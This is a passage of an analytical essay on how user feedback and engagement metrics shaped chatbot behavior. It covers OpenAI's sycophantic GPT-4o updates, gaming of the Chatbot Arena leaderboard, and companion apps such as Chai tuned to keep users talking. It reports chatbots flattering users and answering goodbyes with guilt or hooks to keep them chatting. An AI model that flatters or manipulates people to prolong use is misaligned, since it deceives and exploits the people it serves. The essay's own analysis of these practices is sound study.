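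A second disagreement concerns what OpenAI knew. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, but if they had named the problem and were overruled because of the metrics, it also needed to change who could stop a launch.

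A better test was feasible. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one. The reporters' account of the cause is otherwise close to OpenAI's. Teams that examined HH after the complaints found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### The version that stayed

The rollback returned ChatGPT to a model that still had the sycophancy problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor. Publicly, however, the company promised "more balanced" responses from the restored model.

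On this account, GG's flattery survived because it came with skills that OpenAI wanted to keep, so it could persist even if selection did not favor it. Someone looking only at the sequence of released models could easily mistake its persistence for evidence that users had demanded flattery.

GG may also have mattered more than HH because people used it for longer. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or whether flattery caused them, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. After GPT-5 came out, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it had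 no comparable figure from the spring.

Before the April launch, safety researchers at OpenAI suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Together with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the nudges months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

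### A cooler successor and a protest

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default. It had trained the model to be less sycophantic by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, reports average sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Both comparisons used the latest GPT-4o, so the improvement went beyond undoing the April update.

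OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the score, or whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results. If it did, the model may have learned partly to score well with that grader. Still, a drop of about two thirds within months suggests that flattery was largely under OpenAI's control, as the product-optimization reading predicts. User preferences still influenced GPT-5, which used a router to send each message to a faster or a slower model. OpenAI trained the router partly on which responses users preferred and when they switched models.

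When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying users. He added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). User preference was now influencing which products were available, or at least OpenAI's choice between two of its own.

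OpenAI continued to make the default model more cautious. On October 3 it released a version developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that this work reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Less than two weeks later, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again for users who wanted it. Users could choose personalities such as "friendly" or "quirky".

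That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the memo told anyone to make ChatGPT more flattering.

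This message is the closest match in the GPT-4o story to the population-level selection argument. An executive reportedly described a less validating model as a commercial problem and competition as the reason for urgency. But the story includes no evidence that people had left for warmer rivals, or that the message changed how engineers trained the next model. The goal of 5% more daily users may not reflect competition, since a company with no competitors might also want it.

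OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that the protests shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and lists stronger support for creative work and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm among the results. The company was responding to complaints about coldness, as it had earlier to complaints about flattery. A model can be friendly while disagreeing, so the two complaints aren't exact opposites. But training for warmth can also make a model sycophantic, so OpenAI has a reason to test for both warmth and sycophancy.

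### Did attachment prolong GPT-4o's life?

User protests almost certainly kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT longer. OpenAI had already removed the model when users objected, and the company says it brought the model back because of their feedback. GPT-4o then stayed for about six months, until February 13, 2026, when OpenAI also removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which had been meant to replace it.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o explains why OpenAI brought it back better than it explains how long the model then stayed available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13 along with GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. It described no comparable affection for the others, so the date may have come from a general cleanup. Some users also relied on GPT-4o for creative work, so warmth was only part of its appeal. Business and education customers could keep using it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are chatbots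 configured for a particular purpose. By then, OpenAI had retired GPT-5.1, one of the models that GPT-4o's admirers had helped to shape. Practical needs are a likelier reason for that last extension than love for the model.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure is hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The *Times* investigation had referred to hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make it at least 200,000. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying customers, who had to select it in place of the default. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. By January, the newer models had also gained some of GPT-4o's warmth, so people who liked that warmth had less reason to go back.

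The figure therefore doesn't show how many people prefer a warm chatbot. OpenAI also seems to have weighed the intensity of users' feelings and their numbers differently at different times. A passionate group was enough to get the model restored in August, but OpenAI cited the group's small size when it removed the model in January, and renewed protests did not reverse that decision. Some of the protesters blamed GPT-5.2's safeguards, which OpenAI designed to look for signs of health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

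According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a few users tried to copy the model themselves, using OpenAI's API to set up their own versions and the original to train them. If such copies spread because people loved them, and others trained further models on their output, the process would fit Lewontin's conditions for natural selection much better than OpenAI's release decisions do. There is no sign yet that the copying has spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

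### Did the new launch rules hold?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on imperfect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each deployment, give hands-on testing more weight, and let interested users try some models early. These changes were meant to alter how OpenAI chose among model variants, so that users' reactions would still count but staff would have explicit grounds for overruling them.

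OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5, as such a policy would suggest. After that, its published tests moved toward mental health and dependence. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that its standard safety review now covered emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. With GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it introduced tests in which another AI system plays a difficult user over a long conversation and graders check every reply. These tests could catch a chatbot that starts out sensible but gradually gives in, which a test of a single reply would miss.

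OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) does not include a sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has sections on simulated mental health conversations and on deceiving users, but no heading for sycophancy among its health and alignment tests. These newer tests only partly overlap with the older sycophancy test. For example, a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan without making anyone dependent on it would pass a test of emotional reliance.

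Because the scores are missing, outsiders can't use these reports to check whether GPT-5's improvement lasted. OpenAI may still have run the evaluations, as it had promised to, and not published the results. Even the published results can be hard to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the report on GPT-5.1 contained "vanishingly little detail" about its main safety tests beyond the names of the categories.

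Two later releases provide a little more evidence on whether a bad result can now stop a launch. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, both in the standard test and in simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that it had reviewed safety in live experiments and found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. Two months later, GPT-5.5 Instant scored somewhat lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI again saw no increase in undesirable responses in live use.

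In these decisions, as in April 2025, reassuring data from live users outweighed a warning from another test. The 2025 data showed that people liked the model, whereas in 2026 OpenAI checked whether the model had responded badly. The newer check is an improvement, provided it is sensitive enough to find rare failures. OpenAI acknowledged that its offline and live results differed and said it would investigate why.

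The latest Model Spec, from October 29, 2026, distinguishes more firmly between how a model talks and what it tells people. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, but objectivity remains a stronger default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

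It is hard to decide what counts as style. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the retired guidance included passages on kindness and love of humanity, and argues that these were never just style. If people prefer a warm tone and the model adapts to them, its judgments may also shift, even though the Spec requires it to keep tone and judgment separate.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The version in force in April 2025 also discouraged sycophancy, but it did not stop the update, because the launch process did not test for sycophancy.

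## What did competing for leaderboard votes change?

On a public leaderboard, people compare rival companies' models side by side and every company can see the result, whereas GPT-4o's users were choosing among one company's models. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities launched in May 2023 under the name LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A high rank there became so valuable that developers tested many versions of a model on its visitors, and Meta advertised the score of a version it did not release.

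### How votes become a rank

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Excluding ties, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%. Each score has a margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better after accounting for those margins, so several models can share a rank.

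Developers cared about their Arena rank because visitors ask new questions every day, whereas the questions on an ordinary test can leak into training data. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging "billions of dollars of investment" by these scores. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a second Google model retook the lead the next day. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, infer from such dates that companies were testing several versions at once, since a new model takes more than a week to develop.

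The voters are unrepresentative of chatbot users. Many are software developers, and they like to ask puzzles, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. In 2025 the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents.

### Which traits win votes

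Voters give considerable weight to substance. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's study of Arena votes, found that the models voters rate highly also tend to do well on standard tests, reason better and accept longer inputs. Voters differ from one another mainly over readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. They also have a slight preference for agreement, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured.

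The operators knew early on that style mattered. LMSYS began *Does style matter?* (2024) by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low. Part of the answer was that length and Markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points, strongly affected votes. The ranking changed when the operators adjusted for both.

The adjustment, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in style between the two answers. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is worth 70 points, and A usually writes longer answers. When their answers are equally long, A wins only 54%, worth 28 points. Style control would credit A with 28 points and attribute the other 42 to length. The real calculation does this for all models and several style features at once.

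Adjusting for style can penalize a model unfairly, because an answer may be longer because it is more complete. Any feature missing from the formula also still counts as quality. In 2025 LMArena's operators noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so they added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale to the formula (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). They warn that a positive tone may simply go along with better answers, which votes alone can't rule out. A cleaner test would show voters the same content in different styles, much as Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies to sound warmer.

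### The Maverick that voters saw

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could easily miss the word "experimental". Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first mistook the ranked model for the released one and then added a correction.

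LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emojis. With style control on, it dropped from second to fifth. LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

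Meta's explanation was somewhat evasive. It told The Verge that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimized for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers did with the open model, according to a summary in heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and said the uneven quality people reported came from services that had not yet set the model up properly. That might explain some complaints about the released model, but not why Meta had entered a different one. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, but in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customized for human preference and promised to tighten its policies.

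The experimental version ranked second, thirty places above the released version, and fell only three places when the ranking was adjusted for length and formatting. Emojis and tone, which the adjustment did not cover at the time, may explain much of the remaining gap, but so may better answers, because Meta has not said how else the two versions differed. The difference in rank also exaggerates the gap, because neighboring models often had almost the same score, according to The Decoder.

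Votes also didn't reveal Maverick's serious weakness in understanding long texts. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested comprehension of texts up to 120,000 tokens long. At the full length, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena visitors could not have pasted in a text of that size.

The episode is an odd case of selection because the winning variant has no known successors. Meta used it for publicity and gave developers a different model to download. Votes therefore changed what Meta advertised, but there is no evidence that they made the downloadable model chattier.

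### Twenty-seven variants

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues showed how much testing had taken place out of public view. Many of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

LMArena removed unreleased models from the data it shared, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they started 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. (The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the scores.) Models with names such as "kronus" and "polus" replied that they were Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from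 a university. A separate leaderboard for questions about images had 16 more from Meta. The counts are weak evidence of which company tests most over a whole year, because a model can be wrong about who made it and these months led up to a major Meta launch.

The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, while Reka, a small startup, peaked at 3.3%. These peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's was 34 of 100 battles, and Reka's was 5 of 151. Over the longer period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%.

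Each battle gives a developer a real user's prompt, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

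| Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the general skill. The first column of results shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts. The second column is weaker evidence of overfitting, because practice at answering people's questions is unlikely to teach a model more facts. If Arena prompts resemble what people ask elsewhere, some of the gain was improvement in the general skill.

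### What the operators disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but called several claims false. The two sides often disagreed less than their wording suggested.

**Secret privileges.** LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere submitted private variants only for their study and had never done so before. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one was unclear on this.

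LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The smaller number leaves out models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licenses restrict their use. In the revised paper, from May 2025, 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and 83 others with open weights received 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena was right that 8.8% was misleading for open models as a whole, though proprietary models still received 61.4% of the data.

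**Identical models received different scores.** Cohere submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena answered that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, and it fits the researchers' argument that a developer who may keep the better of two scores benefits from chance differences like this one.

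**The value of Arena data.** Singh and colleagues reported a relative gain of 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure human votes. The revised abstract specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard.

LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This explains why those labs' models appear more often, but the labs still get more data as a result.

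Cohere Labs also corrected its figures for Google's pre-release testing, as The Logic noted. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that almost never appeared in battles any more, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena would also label a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

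LMArena did not agree to publish the scores of variants that developers never release. The researchers considered this the most urgent reform, along with a cap of perhaps three variants at a time. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking, and wanted each top model to be listed with the number of other variants it had beaten.

### Luck and real change

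The sharpest disagreement was over how many points a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. LMArena disputed a claim of 100 points or more, which came from a simulation that drew random scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which would shrink toward zero as new votes arrived. The body of the revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still has the older figure of 100 points for ten.

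An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A developer submits 27 equally good variants. After about 1,200 votes each, the measurement error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 20 points too high. With new voters, it would fall back to the average.

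Now suppose that the variants also truly differ, with a spread of 10 points. The squares of independent spreads add, so the scores have a spread of √(100 + 100), or about 14, and the winner scores about 28 points above average. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences, so on average half of the winner's lead, 14 points, is real, and the other 14 points would disappear in a score based on new votes.

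Animal breeders know this calculation as the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average. Heritability is the share of the variance that parents pass on, and the response is how far the offspring exceed the old average. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are two kilograms heavier than average, and heritability is one half, the next generation's fleeces will be one kilogram heavier. On the leaderboard, a retest with new voters takes the place of the next generation.

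| True spread of the 27 variants | Measurement error | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

LMArena's 11-point figure estimates the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes per variant, the error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. The researchers' 50-point figure also includes real differences between variants, and it depends almost entirely on how large those differences are, which outsiders don't know. The one published hint is that two different versions of a Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is partly noise.

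LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects to mixing the two, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" The objection is fair if the variant that wins votes is also the more useful one, but "real" in the table means only that new visitors would vote the same way. Suppose the true spread of 10 comes from two independent sources, usefulness with a spread of 6 and a pleasing style with a spread of 8 (36 + 64 = 100). Then about 5 of the 14 real points come from usefulness and 9 from style, as the covariance rule from reward training predicts.

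Collecting more votes, LMArena's remedy for lucky winners, also makes the leaderboard more efficient at selecting for whatever pleases its voters. The third row of the table has four times as many votes as the second, and the part due to luck falls from 14 points to 4 while the real part rises from 14 to 18.

Leaderboard rank is relative, so one developer's product optimization can lower another's place. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival submitted only one. A company that disliked this practice and avoided it would lose places to those that used it. This competitive pressure affects developers' behavior first, and it affects models' traits only if the winning variants are the ones people get to use.

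### The leaderboard in late 2026

The dispute did not hurt Arena's business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, every major lab used the leaderboard and the company's paid evaluation service had revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. If the paying customers include the labs it ranks, Arena has a reason to keep them happy that the university project lacked.

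*The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models held the top five places on Arena's leaderboard in July. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1504. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was twelfth with 1489. The September figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which notes that the scores reflect subjective preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. Arena also runs separate leaderboards for web development, video and agents.

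In April 2025, by contrast, Willison complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was in 20th place. That same month the model ranked first by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. A few large customers can sway that ranking, and price affects it too, but the people paying for models still wanted different things from the people voting on them. Anthropic's later rise could mean that its models improved in ways visitors notice, that it learned to write in the style they like, or that Arena's scoring changed. The rankings alone don't show which explanation is right.

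Luck matters less at the top of the leaderboard than it did, at least for models with many votes. Fable 5 had 27,189 votes by September. If the first 3,000 had overstated its score by 13 points, the rest would have reduced the error to between one and two points. Luck affects new entries more, and IT之家 lists the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, as preliminary.

Style may matter more now that the leading models' scores are so close. The top ten all had at least 1492 points, which put them within 15 points of first place. A style that wins 52 of every 100 votes against an otherwise equal model gives a 14-point lead.

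## What happens when companion apps are tuned to keep people talking?

A companion app depends on people returning to the same character for weeks, whereas a leaderboard visitor compares two answers and leaves. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes companion chatbots as products with a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. Most of their developers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they have a strong reason to train the chatbots to increase time spent and return visits. Chai Research, a small company whose app offers user-made characters, has published an unusually clear account of how to do this.

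### Learning from whether people reply

Chai's users shaped the product before the company trained any models on their behavior. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from early 2025, the founder William Beauchamp recalls that nobody wanted his news and recipe bots. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and about 20 people talked with it for an average of 20 minutes. He also noticed that "if the AI gave a person a compliment, they would love it". When Chai later let users create their own characters, they made bullies to argue with and many kinds of romantic partner.

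*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai trained its chatbots on user behavior. The researchers started with GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They labeled replies as good or bad based on what the user did next. Under the continuation label, a reply was good if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. Under the regeneration label, it was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and in one version the researchers counted only four-star replies as good.

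They trained reward models on these labels, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same.

In A/B tests, the researchers compared this system with the same chatbot without a reward model. Their summary reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, measured in user messages per session. In the detailed results, the largest gain from a reward model alone is 51%, with 12 million continuation labels. The same number of regeneration labels produced a gain of 21%. Predicting four-star ratings produced a gain of about 1%, within the margin of error, perhaps because 84% of ratings were four stars.

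For the most informative test, the researchers assigned new users to different reward models and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

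These are relative changes. If 10% of users with the plain chatbot were still active on day 30 (an invented figure), about 13% would have been active with the best reward model.

The 70% gain in length and the 30% gain in retention came from different models, though according to the paper's summary the first "translates to" the second. The model with the retention gain lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the model with the longest conversations kept the fewest users of the three. Luck may explain part of that result, since the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is only about twice its margin of error. Still, the result suggests that a conversation can run long for reasons that don't bring people back.

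### Why a reply is an ambiguous signal

People may write again because they are enjoying themselves, or because the character asked a question, annoyed them, or made them feel guilty about leaving. All of these replies get the same label, so the reward model can't distinguish them. Retention has the same weakness because, like the count of returning ChatGPT users, it includes people who wish they had stayed away. To separate enjoyment from compulsion, a developer would need other evidence, such as whether people later think the time was well spent or what happens when they try to stop.

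The continuation label also marks the last reply in every conversation as a failure. Irvine and colleagues got the best results when they marked the last two. A kind "good night" to someone who needs to sleep therefore counts against the chatbot as much as a dull remark that drove the person away. The regeneration label mostly avoids this problem, since few people would ask for a different "good night". That may be one reason it improved retention more, though the researchers did not test this.

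Choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened Chai's conversations by a further 14%, but it took more computing, and the researchers worried about delay. When they deliberately slowed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, whereas a reward model ten times as large added 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage in learning what keeps them talking.

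### Models that compete for Chai's users

A 30-day retention test is slow, and Chai later found a faster way to choose models. It let outside developers submit models through a platform called Chaiverse. According to a Chai Research engineering post, a submission usually starts as a fine-tuned version of an open model, most often Meta's Llama, on the public site Hugging Face. The developer runs one command, and Chai copies the model to its servers.

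Users who opt into an "arena mode" then rate the new model by voting between pairs of replies, as on Chatbot Arena. Chai calculates an Elo score from about 5,000 replies, using a rating method from chess that has much the same formula as Bradley-Terry. Beauchamp told Latent Space that this takes about three hours and that Chai was testing 20 to 50 models a day. The company disregards the bottom 80%. It can also combine good models, for example by randomly sending half of all messages to a clever model and half to a funny one.

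The contest has determined which model ordinary users get. Chai Research's *Introducing: Chaiverse-v0.0.1 65B* reports that the company tried more than 7,000 models with users in 12 months and that a crowdsourced system replaced its previous model as the default for everyone.

This is the closest any of the three cases comes to selection among many competing models. Developers copy the weights of an existing model and alter them. Chai copies the submissions and keeps serving those that users prefer. Developers then build their next submission on whatever raised their score. They can also copy one another, because Chai points newcomers to past winners' models and datasets as starting points. The company advertised a $1 million prize, but Beauchamp said paying developers did not make them submit more often. He thought many were content to watch their score rise.

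Chai's contest plausibly meets Lewontin's three conditions: the models vary, users' choices determine which ones stay in service, and fine-tuned models inherit much from the models they come from. But Chai has not published a record of which submissions were derived from which or how their traits changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from copying winners and how much from developers' new ideas. Because Chai also sets the score, owns the servers and can reject a winner, the contest is a case of domestication, in which people control which systems are copied and released.

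The score has its own bias. Beauchamp said he could make any model "20% funnier" in such comparisons by training it to swear, and he worried about mistaking this for real progress. Chai also gets results faster by having users make a choice that takes seconds, instead of measuring whether they return. This risks the same reliance on short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed for the problems with its GPT-4o update.

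Competition between apps is harder to interpret. Beauchamp said people switch easily, and that around October 2024 Chai's users stopped calling Character.AI the better app and began to prefer Chai. But he also said an app spending $100,000 a day on advertising would get 90% of new users if its rival spent nothing. He suspected that Character.AI had cut its advertising after its founders left, giving other apps room to grow. A companion app can therefore gain usage share without any change in how its characters behave.

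### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of very long ones. A person who says goodbye clearly wants to stop, so the chatbot's reply is a good place to look for pressure to stay.

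The researchers audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, that the character would suffer, or that the user needed its permission to go.

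PolyBuzz gave manipulative answers to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

The audit doesn't show that training for engagement caused this behavior. Chai had published a method that counts every goodbye as a failure, yet its app had the lowest rate of the behavior apart from Flourish, though Chai may have trained differently by 2025. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and the users who wrote those characters may have wanted them to be clingy. Friends also say things like "You're leaving already?" De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Flourish shows that a companion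 app can let people leave, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. But one app is too few to show that the business model is the reason.

The experiments provide better evidence of how such answers affect people. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply and let people leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 different people read a short goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

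| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Wish to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

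Every manipulative answer kept people talking longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained the effect of promising one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other manipulative answers. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of them. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those promised one more thing were much more curious than those given a plain goodbye (about 68 against 51 on a 100-point scale), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative answer. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

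The hook drew an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 for the plain goodbye, even though people enjoyed it no more. A reward model trained on the continuation label from such conversations would therefore learn to score the hook higher.

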